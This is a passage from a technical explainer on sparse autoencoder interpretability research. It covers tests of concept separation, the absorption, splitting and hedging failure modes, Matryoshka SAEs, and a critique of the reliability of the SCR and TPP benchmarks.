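The attributes in the name prompts are independent, but concepts in ordinary text seldom are. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues controlled the link between concepts. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with a probabilistic grammar, which builds each sentence through random choices with fixed probabilities. Each sentence has a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

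To correlate two concepts, the researchers repeated sentences that had a chosen pair of values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain. They trained new SAEs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B at correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The concepts remained uncorrelated in the test sentences.

The comparison included the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), a recent design that learns from the differences between the activations of two sentences. Theory suggests that it can recover concepts that ordinary SAEs may not.

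### The mean correlation coefficient

The simpler of the study's two correlational measures is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept value $z_j$, such as "past tense", it takes the latent whose activation correlates most strongly with that value in the training data. It then measures the correlation again on the test data and averages the results:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{corr}_{\text{test}}\big(h_{i(j)},\, z_j\big), \qquad i(j) = \arg\max_i \big|\text{corr}_{\text{train}}(h_i, z_j)\big|$$

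Scores are averaged over the values of each concept, then over the four concepts. A final score of 1 means that every value has a latent that tracks it perfectly.

The uncorrelated test data make this measure stricter than the F1 scores on the chess positions. In the collection of 100 coloured objects, colour and shape correlate at 0.8, and the latent for red round objects correlates with "red" at 0.90. In a collection with 25 objects of each kind, the latent's correlation with "red" drops to 0.58. A latent for red alone would score 1 in both collections.

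Linear probes scored highest, by a wide margin in most cases, until the correlation reached 0.9. Their scores held steady up to 0.5 and then worsened. SSAEs and TopK SAEs did best among the methods without labels, and the SSAEs' average stayed steady even at a correlation of 1. However, only two of the eleven values were correlated, and together they make up about 15% of the average, so a large drop on both would barely change it. Mueller and colleagues point out that no method can be expected to separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions.

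SAEs that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as the best ones trained on the grammar's sentences. Mueller and colleagues conclude that finding a concept may not require specially made data, but that researchers who already know which concepts to look for should use a supervised method.

### Four scores for where a concept sits

A low MCC doesn't reveal what went wrong, so the study added a group of measures known as DCI-ES. It uses four of them:

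| Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Disentanglement | Each latent helps to predict only one concept |
| Completeness | One latent does most of the work of predicting each concept |
| Informativeness | A classifier can read the concept from all the latents together |
| Explicitness | Even a very simple classifier can do so |

For disentanglement, the researchers train classifiers to predict each concept from the latents and record how important each latent is. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of latent $i$'s importance that belongs to concept $j$, its score is

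$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

where $K$ is the number of concepts. A latent that matters for only one concept scores 1, and a latent that matters equally for all of them scores 0. With four concepts, a latent that matters equally for two scores 0.5. Completeness uses the same calculation with latents and concepts exchanged. It is narrower than completeness in the ablation tests, where a whole set of latents may share the concept.

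All the SAE designs scored high on every measure except completeness. The models' own neurons scored lower on those measures. The earlier figure of about ten latents per concept holds for most designs, but probes on the ReLU SAEs were still improving at 50 latents.

### Why the scores did not predict steering

Despite these good scores, steering had the large side effects described earlier. The table gives the results at a weak and a strong correlation. Selectivity is again the change in the target divided by the sum of the side effects. Independence compares how much a concept changes when its own latent is steered with how much it changes when the other concepts' latents are steered.

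| SAE | Correlation | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Average selectivity is below 1 in every row, so the combined side effects are larger than the intended effect. The best individual concepts reached selectivities as high as 1.29. The average side effect on each value is smaller than the intended effect. Steering towards "science" can affect seven values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.84 means an average side effect of about 17% of the intended change, and 0.29 means about 49%.

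Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 improved six of the twelve scores and worsened the other six. The side effects therefore can't come mainly from the correlation the researchers added, though an average over all the concepts would show only part of its influence.

The ReLU results may not apply to SAEs as researchers normally use them. Nearly half of the ReLU SAEs' latents were active on a typical input to Pythia, compared with 2.4% for the TopK SAEs and 0.2% for a published SAE trained on ordinary text. Poor selectivity in SAEs this dense is weak evidence that sparser SAEs would also be unselective.

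Mueller and colleagues also checked whether latents interfere with one another. They steered two latents at once and compared the effect with the sum of the two separate effects. The two matched with an $R^2$ of 0.98 or higher in every case, so each latent produces its side effects by itself. For the SSAEs, this match is nearly guaranteed, because the researchers trained both them and the probes on the last layer, and a linear probe's response to two added vectors is always the sum of its responses to each. The match is more informative for the other designs, which edit a middle layer. It also suggests that one latent's side effects could be used to cancel another's, which is how a learned mask might isolate a concept with impure latents.

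MCC and DCI-ES did not detect the side effects because they depend only on when latents fire, not on the directions that the latents add or on how later layers process the result. With the SSAEs, no later layer lies between the edit and the probe, but selectivity was only 0.29 to 0.50, so the directions themselves must contain parts of other concepts.

### Changing the picture and watching the latents

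In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the output vectors of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They changed one attribute of an image and observed which latents responded, whereas the other tests edit latents and observe the output.

An image-editing model produced the pairs, which form two sets. synCUB contains 2,933 pairs of bird photographs in which, for example, a plain breast becomes spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. synCOCO contains 2,534 everyday scenes, each shown with and without a particular object, such as a car or an umbrella.

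The researchers first chose a set of latents for each attribute, using the original photographs and their human labels. A greedy procedure picks the latent that best matches the labels, sets aside the images on which that latent fires, and looks for another that matches the remaining images. It stops when adding a latent no longer raises the F1 score, or when the set has three latents. The set counts as "on" if any of its latents fires, so it can represent a concept that is split across several latents, such as the knight on f3, which is split across five.

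The score then compares the two images in each pair:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the state of the added attribute's set, where "on" is 1 and "off" is 0. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" set always switches on and the "plain" set always switches off, the score is $1 - (-1) = 2$. In the everyday scenes, objects only disappear, so the maximum score is 1.

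Trained SAEs scored clearly above zero, while an untrained SAE and random activations scored close to zero. For TopK SAEs on the bird images with CLIP, the match with human labels kept improving as the SAEs grew to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The decline was milder with DINOv2. On the everyday scenes, also with CLIP, the two measures were almost uncorrelated across SAEs when the researchers used sets of up to three latents.

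A good match between a latent and a concept can be misleading. The procedure chose one latent for "sports ball", and the four images that activated it most were all related to tennis, but one contained no ball. Removing the ball from a tennis scene might well leave such a latent active.

### Drift, and a kind of mixing that goes unseen

TAPAScore measures only the attributes that change. To check the others, Klotz and colleagues measured how often the sets for untouched attributes switched on or off. The average rate was 0.21 for the birds and 0.12 for the scenes, which they describe as low. But if a bird image has 40 untouched attributes, a rate of 0.21 means that about eight of their sets switch when only one attribute should have changed. The edited images may have caused some of this switching. Reviewers rejected about one in ten bird pairs in a blind check of pairs that had passed automatic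 screening.

Even a perfect result would not show that the latents can be edited separately. Suppose we change only the colour of each object in the coloured-objects example and test three SAEs. The first has separate latents for colours and shapes, the second has latents only for red round and blue square objects, and the third has a latent for each of the four combinations of colour and shape.

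| Latents | TAPAScore for colour | Shape sets that switch | Effect of zeroing the "red" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, round, square | 2 | none | removes only colour |
| Red round, blue square | 1 | half | removes colour and shape from red round objects |
| All four combinations | 2 | none | removes colour and shape from all red objects |

The second SAE fails the test, even though its "red round" latent had a high F1 score of 0.95 on the original collection. The test can't distinguish the first SAE from the third, because when a red round object turns blue, "red round" switches off and "blue round" switches on, so the set for "round" stays on. The mixing is in the directions, which the test doesn't use.

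### What control over the inputs leaves out

Paired images rule out co-occurrence as an explanation for a latent's response, provided that the edit changed only one thing. That is hard to achieve, and reviewers rejected 36% of the everyday scenes that had passed the automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. The labels also limit the test. Latents matched to "orange upperparts" also fired on birds with orange underparts, so they seem to track the colour but not its location.

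Every sentence from the grammar has a label for all four concepts, so researchers can check directly for side effects on those concepts. They can't use these labels to detect damage to anything else, such as grammatical number or the topic within a domain. A small grammar probably expresses each concept through a limited vocabulary, so latents for particular words may be enough to detect the concept, much as pronouns were enough to detect gender in the biographies. The researchers also linked only one pair of values at a time, while ordinary text contains many linked concepts.

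The name prompts give the most detailed reference, but only for a single task in one small model. On that task, SAEs trained on web text had far less success than SAEs trained on the task itself, whereas in the grammar study SAEs trained on ordinary text did about as well as the others. The results are compatible because the first concerns edits and the second concerns detection. The concepts also differ. A general SAE is likely to learn tense and sentiment, but to have few latents for which of two names came first in a sentence.

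All three studies depend on people choosing the right concepts. Makelov and colleagues tested their choice more directly than the others did, by trying other ways of describing their prompts. None worked better, and one that was more detailed led to almost the same directions as the original three attributes. They still warn that a very different description might fit the model equally well, and that an SAE could fail the test because it had learned that description instead.

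## Why concepts share latents or scatter over many

On the sentences with two names, SAEs had few latents for the repeated name and scattered the order of the names over ten or more. The training loss helps explain both failures. One of its terms rewards accurate reconstruction and the other rewards using few latents, and an SAE can sometimes do better on either by mixing concepts or breaking them up. Researchers have described three main ways this happens: absorption and splitting, which get worse as an SAE gets wider, and hedging, which gets worse as it gets narrower, so no width avoids all three.

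### A latent for every mammal except pigs

Absorption affects concepts in a hierarchy, where one entails the other. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of pigs and mammals. Suppose an SAE processes 1,000 tokens, of which 20 refer to pigs and 80 to other mammals. If it has one latent for mammals and one for pigs, both fire on every pig. But the mammal latent could skip pigs, provided that the pig latent's direction also contained "mammal". The reconstruction would be just as good, and fewer latents would be active:

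| Tokens | Active latents with "mammal" and "pig" | Active latents with "mammal except pig" and "pig" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pigs | 40 | 20 |
| 80 other mammals | 80 | 80 |
| 900 others | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 100 |

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that the sparsity penalty falls in the same way. Let $m$ and $p$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "mammal" and "pig", so that the activation for a pig is $m + p$. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). On a pig, the mammal latent has the value $1 - \delta$, while the pig latent has the value 1 and the direction $p + \delta m$. The reconstruction is

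$$(1 - \delta)\,m + (p + \delta m) = m + p$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. If $q_{\text{pig}}$ and $q_{\text{other}}$ are the shares of tokens that refer to pigs and to other mammals, the average penalty is

$$q_{\text{pig}}\,(2 - \delta) + q_{\text{other}}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so training favours full absorption. The proof lets the pig latent's direction grow longer than 1. If the length is fixed at 1, the latent's value must rise to $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ instead, but the sum of the two values on a pig still falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises.

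The proof covers only this family of solutions, so Chanin and colleagues also trained a small SAE on artificial data with four concepts. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept could occur only alongside another, the latent for the broader concept did not fire if the narrower one was present. That latent was still partly suppressed when the narrower concept occurred alongside the broader one 95% of the time, with its value dropping from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

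### The word "short" and the letter S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using spelling, where the right answers are known. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", trained a linear probe for each letter, and searched for matching latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs. No SAE's latents detected first letters as well as the probes did.

In one SAE with 16,000 latents, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the S probe as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

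The researchers then zeroed latents to see which ones the model relied on. For "short", zeroing the latent for that word reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the S direction from this latent's direction, zeroing the latent had no significant effect. The latent for "short" had therefore taken over the role of encoding that the word starts with S.

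Chanin and colleagues counted a token as absorbed if the main latents for its letter were silent, the probe still detected the letter, and one other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with width and sparsity. The true rate is probably higher, because their count leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorption.

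For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replaced this count with a fraction. The original method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the last token and editing the word itself no longer matters. The new score compares how much each group of latents adds along the probe's direction $w$, scaled to length 1:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} h_i\, d_i \cdot w}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} h_i\, d_i \cdot w + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} h_i\, d_i \cdot w}$$

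If the main latents add 1 unit of "starts with S" and the absorbing latents add 3, the score for that token is 0.75.

Gender shows the same pattern. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several widths on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because "Lily" had a separate latent.

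Gaps like this should lower the SCR score. Zeroing the general latent for female words leaves the gender of "Lily" in place. A latent for one name fires too rarely to get a high attribution score, so a set of 20 latents would miss most names. For the same reason, the accuracy of a targeted TPP probe should drop less. A larger set would include more of the name latents, but zeroing each one also removes any other information its direction carries.

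On RAVEL, absorption should do the most harm to pairs such as country and continent, where one attribute entails the other. Suppose a latent for France has absorbed "Europe", and an edit is meant to change only the continent. Setting the latent to its value for Tokyo also changes the country, which lowers isolation. Leaving the latent unchanged keeps part of the old continent, which lowers the Cause score. One of these errors remains whether or not a learned mask selects that latent.

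### Breaking a concept into finer pieces

In splitting, specialized latents completely replace a latent for a general concept. For example, Bussmann and colleagues describe how a wider SAE may replace a latent for punctuation marks with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each new latent's direction contains both "punctuation" and the particular mark, so one active latent represents both concepts. Bussmann and colleagues also cite earlier research in which only a third of the latents in an SAE of twice the width represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

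Splitting a concept across latents can be harmless. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". A researcher can easily find both and use them together. To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split each time the added latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03.

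If a concept is split over several latents that contain nothing else, only the number of latents should matter. Coverage, from the chess experiments, should fall because it uses only the best latent, as when five latents represent one knight. SCR and TPP should also fall if the concept has more latents than the chosen set can hold, and they should recover as the set grows. RAVEL should fall least because its learned mask can select as many latents as it needs. But the latents for punctuation marks contain more than the concept "punctuation", so zeroing all of them also removes the difference between a comma and a period.

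### Too few latents for correlated concepts

Hedging comes from the reconstruction term of the loss. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated concepts because this lowers its reconstruction error, even without a sparsity penalty.

One of their examples has two concepts with perpendicular directions of length 1, and an SAE with a single latent. The first concept occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with the second in 10%, and the other inputs are empty. The latent could represent the first concept perfectly and ignore the second. But a latent that points mostly towards the first concept (0.96) and slightly towards the second (0.29) has a lower average error:

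| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, pure latent | Squared error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept alone | 30% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Both concepts | 10% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Squared error penalizes one large error more than several small ones, so the loss is lower when both kinds of input are reconstructed slightly wrong. The resulting mixed latent makes edits inaccurate. When both concepts are present, zeroing it removes about a third of the second concept along with the first. When only the first is present, zeroing it subtracts some of the second concept from an activation that contained none.

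Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on several versions of this example. The latent represented only one concept when the two were independent, but it included a negative component of the second when they tended to exclude each other. A stronger sparsity penalty corrected the mixing only when the concepts were positively correlated and each could occur alone. With enough latents for both concepts, the SAE learned correlated concepts correctly, as long as neither entailed the other. Extra width therefore removes hedging, but absorption becomes possible once the SAE has latents for both a broad concept and a narrow one.

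No one knows the full list of concepts in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unextended copy on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, that part should leave the old latent's direction. So they measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions.

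On Gemma-2-2B, this measure was far higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but it stayed above zero even at 65,536. In another SAE, a single added latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the added latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. This fits the account well, but it is only one case.

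Hedging should lower isolation on all three tests, and larger latent sets won't reliably help because each latent's direction is itself impure. TPP may be especially affected because its professions are mutually exclusive. In a narrow SAE, a latent for dentists could have a negative "accountant" component, and zeroing that latent would make the accountant probe more likely to give a positive result.

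### How Matryoshka training keeps general latents

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, counter absorption by making small groups of latents reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. The largest ones that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents in a fixed order. For each batch of activations, training went as follows:

1. The encoder computes the values of all the latents and keeps only the largest ones. The rule, called BatchTopK, fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number on each input.
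2. The decoder rebuilds each activation from the first 2,048 latents only, and the squared error is recorded.
3. The decoder adds the contributions of the next 4,096 latents and the error is recorded again. This continues for the first 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536 latents.
4. Training adjusts the weights to lower the sum of the five errors.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - \Big(b_D + \sum_{i \le k} h_i\, d_i\Big) \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

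where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of five group sizes, $b_D$ is the decoder's constant vector and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is a standard extra term that keeps latents from going unused.

The pig example shows why this works. Suppose the mammal latent is in the first group and the pig latent is in a later one. With separate latents, the first group rebuilds $m$ from a pig's activation $m + p$ and misses only $p$, for a squared error of 1. With full absorption, the mammal latent does not fire on pigs, so the first group rebuilds nothing and its error is 2. The complete set of latents has no error in either case, so an ordinary SAE's reconstruction loss does not penalize absorption. The Matryoshka loss penalizes it every time a pig appears.

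Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of the same width. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs also scored highest on SCR and TPP, as they did in SAEBench, but they took about 50% longer to train and their reconstructions were slightly worse. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about as well from their reconstructions as from those of competing designs.

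### Balancing absorption against hedging

The first group in a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a narrow SAE, and hedging is worst in narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. In the pig example, the first group could lower its error further by tilting the mammal latent slightly towards "pig".

Absorption and hedging have opposite effects on the encoder of a general latent. Absorption makes the mammal latent respond less to pigs, and hedging makes it respond more. Chanin and colleagues tried to cancel the two effects by giving each group's error its own weight $\beta_k$. In a toy example with one broad concept and three narrow ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave an almost perfect result.

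The Gemma-2-2B experiments used five groups ranging from 128 to 32,768 latents, with each group's weight set to a fixed multiple of the next larger group's. A multiple of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and a multiple of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. Over ten training runs per setting, a multiple of about 0.75 gave better results on TPP and splitting than either extreme and kept absorption low. With this multiple, the weights range from 1 for the full SAE down to 0.32 for the smallest group.

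SCR scores instead improved at higher multiples. Chanin and colleagues say they don't fully understand why, since SCR and TPP should measure the same thing. One possible reason is that SCR removes broad concepts, such as gender or sentiment, while TPP removes narrower ones, such as single professions and product categories. The SCR concepts are broad enough to belong in the innermost groups, so extra weight on those groups may help. Chanin and colleagues also show that one set of weights can't always balance every concept, and suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

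### Wider SAEs and lower scores

SAEBench allows a direct test of how width affects separation, because Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs, of seven types and three widths, on the same data. On Gemma-2-2B, wider SAEs of every type generally reconstructed activations better, and a language model could predict more accurately when their latents would fire. But in most types, absorption rose with width and, as noted earlier, SCR scores fell. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, SCR, TPP and absorption all got worse with width.

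Matryoshka SAEs went against the trend, with SCR scores that generally improved with width and absorption that rose only slightly. They also had the best RAVEL scores among SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, but this advantage was smaller or absent in narrower SAEs.

Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents should reduce hedging, which Chanin and colleagues found to be severe at the lower end of that range. If the scores of ordinary SAEs fall anyway, the harm from absorption and splitting probably outweighs the benefit of less hedging. Karvonen and colleagues similarly suggest that wider SAEs break concepts into finer pieces, while Matryoshka SAEs also keep the general latents.

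A simpler explanation for the lower scores of wider SAEs is that the test zeroes the same number of latents in every SAE, and 20 latents are a smaller share of a wide SAE than of a narrow one. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues compared the SCR scores of SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, zeroing six different numbers of latents between 5 and 500. For most SAE types, the wider SAEs still scored lower.

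This check does not equalize the share, since both SAEs in each comparison still lose the same number of latents, but it does cover a range of set sizes. If the concept had only split into clean pieces, a set of 500 latents should have caught nearly all of them and closed the gap. The gap persisted, which suggests that some pieces also carry other concepts, as in absorption. The evidence from the largest sets is weaker, though, because the ranking of SAE types no longer holds at 500 latents.

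Standard ReLU SAEs are a problem for this explanation. They had the most absorption of any type in SAEBench, and it got worse with width. Yet according to the caption to the comparison of set sizes, they and the Matryoshka SAEs were the types whose SCR scores improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although the paper's main text says that only Matryoshka SAEs improve with width. The ReLU SAEs started from the lowest scores, so they had the most room to improve, but absorption on first letters doesn't determine the SCR score by itself.

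Training may also be a factor. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the latents of a wide SAE, which tend to be more specialized, had fewer training examples each. This can't be the full explanation, since the Matryoshka SAEs were trained on the same data and improved.

Absorption depends on how well an SAE is trained. In the first release of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other types. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. They think the earlier result came from many dead latents, which never fire. An SAE with many dead latents is narrower than its nominal width, so the width effect should lower its absorption.

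### How many latents should be active

The best sparsity level also differs between tests. RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range, while SCR scores were highest at moderate values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs have to pack several concepts into each active latent. Sparsity favoured the latent for red round things over separate latents for colour and shape for the same reason, and this effect should weaken when more latents can be active.

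But that explanation should apply to SCR as well, and a high L0 might raise the RAVEL and TPP scores for other reasons. Because RAVEL in SAEBench leaves out the reconstruction error, SAEs with more active latents, which reconstruct better, should spoil fewer unrelated answers. These SAEs also give the learned mask more latents to combine. The dense, untrained SAE scores relatively well on TPP, which suggests that density alone can raise that score.

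Latents also tend to be harder for people to interpret at high L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all eight evaluations.

The results for Pythia-160M differ substantially from those for Gemma-2-2B on SCR, TPP and absorption. Karvonen and colleagues base their main conclusions on the larger model, so the evidence for the effects of width and design comes mostly from one layer of one model.

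### Other designs aimed at separation

Several later designs try to address the remaining weaknesses of Matryoshka SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training keeps the early latents general but does not guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every training run or at every level of sparsity. It aims to make the learned latents more consistent and less redundant. A researcher who finds a good latent for gender in one SAE would then have a better chance of finding it again in another.

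*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from first letters to families of related concepts, and compares its SAE design with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 at matched sparsity. The wider test is useful because most measurements of absorption use spelling, and the results may not carry over to concepts like gender or geography.

*Tree SAE* (2026), a design that learns a hierarchy of latents, also checks for latents that combine independent concepts, such as "red triangle". Like Bussmann and colleagues, it averages each latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour and treats a high average as a sign that latents share parts. Matryoshka SAEs had a considerably lower average than other types.

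This measure detects only some combinations. If the directions for colours and shapes are perpendicular, a latent for red round objects and one for red squares have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain "red". A latent for red round objects and one for blue squares have a similarity of 0, the same as two pure latents, even though changing either one alters both colour and shape.

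## Whether the scores measure what they claim to

SCR, TPP and RAVEL each reduce the separation of concepts to one number, and researchers use these numbers to choose between SAE designs. This works only if the numbers are stable when someone repeats the test and rise when an SAE separates concepts better. David Chanin, who led the research on absorption and hedging, checked both conditions in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, presented at ICML 2026. He concludes that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. Chanin is also a co-author of SAEBench, which includes both tests.

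### The evidence first offered for SCR and TPP

When Karvonen and colleagues introduced the two scores, they gave three reasons to trust them. The scores rose on average during training, they clearly separated TopK and JumpReLU SAEs from standard ones, and they changed little when a language model filtered out latents that looked irrelevant.

Reconstruction accuracy would also pass the first two checks, because it improves with training and, in Chanin's experiments, distinguished between SAEs more clearly than any other score. A score that tracked reconstruction accuracy without measuring concept separation would therefore do just as well on these checks.

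The correlations of 0.81 and 0.88 between scores with and without the language model's filter are also weaker evidence than they appear. Both versions use the same probes, texts and formula, and many of the same latents, so their scores should agree whatever they measure. In TPP, a latent that responded to both dentists and accountants could also pass the filter for both.

### Repeating a test on the same SAE

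Chanin first measured the tests' noise. He ran each test five times on one public SAE with 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He changed only the random seed, which controls choices such as how the test samples its data, so any difference between a test's five scores comes from the test.

If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs that each get a single run must differ by at least

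$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the usual 95% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for the fact that five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. The table applies this formula to a selection of the results.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
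| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.08 |
| RAVEL, Iso | 0.736 | 0.018 | 0.07 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

With 20 latents, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the score itself. SCR is less noisy. SAEBench reports margins of 30% to 40% between Matryoshka SAEs and other types. On a score of 0.26, that would be 0.08 to 0.10, about three times the smallest reliable difference in SCR. This noise is therefore unlikely to explain the largest published differences in SCR, but it could easily explain small ones.

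RAVEL's Disentangle score varies much less between runs than Cause and Iso, the two scores it averages. If Cause and Iso varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The measured value is 0.001, so they must move in opposite directions by almost equal amounts. This is plausibly because each run learns a slightly different mask, and a mask that changes the target more often also changes more of the answers that should stay the same. Chanin recommends Disentangle and advises against Cause and Iso because they are noisy. But only the separate scores show whether an edit fails on isolation, so averaging each of them over several seeds would be a better remedy.

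By Chanin's formula, averaging over five seeds per SAE lowers the threshold to about 1.5 standard deviations, although his text gives about 1.0. The noise also depends on the SAE. For one trained on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of TPP with 20 latents was only 0.001.

### Synthetic data with known features

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. To test for that, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality he could calculate directly, so he used artificial activations. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a generator that produces activations by adding up known feature directions, as the superposition picture assumes. Its standard model has 16,384 features, some far more frequent than others. About two-thirds of the features form small hierarchies, in which a narrow feature can occur only alongside a broader one, just as every pig is also a mammal.

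Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, in five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, which he assumed would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. To measure the SAEs' true quality, he paired latents with features and averaged how closely their directions aligned. He also found the feature that each latent tracked best and calculated the F1 score between the two. He then built artificial versions of SCR, TPP and sparse probing, which trains a classifier on the few latents that best predict a concept.

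The table gives rank correlations between the test scores and the two measures of quality. A value of 1 means that the test score and the quality measure rank the SAEs in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Test and number of latents | Match of directions | Match of firing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16, single features | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, 16, combinations of features | 0.87 | 0.51 |
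| SCR, 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 100 | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

Chanin counts a test as successful if it tracks either measure, so TPP fails with 10 latents and seems to succeed with 100 or more. But he also ran TPP on features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, where the score should be unrelated to quality. For those features, the correlations with the match of directions were even higher, at 0.75 and 0.71 for the two larger sets of latents. TPP scores evidently depend on something besides having a clean latent for each class, and Chanin suspects some form of mixing between learned and unlearned features.

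The case against SCR depends on the number of latents. With 10 latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, SCR's correlation is 0.65, as high as some of those for sparse probing. The correlation is still positive at 20, the number SAEBench uses for its main results, but negative from 50 upwards.

Chanin included a perfect SAE, with the true directions and activation values. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The fixed set size may explain this. In the artificial test, the spurious concept is either a single feature or an "either-or" of two, so a perfect SAE represents it with one or two latents. Zeroing ten also removes eight or nine others, which is useless or harmful. If an SAE spreads the concept over ten latents, zeroing each of them helps remove it. SCR would therefore penalize SAEs that use few latents per concept more heavily as the set grows,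 which fits the increasingly negative correlations. If this is right, the problem is the fixed number of latents more than the idea of removing a spurious concept.

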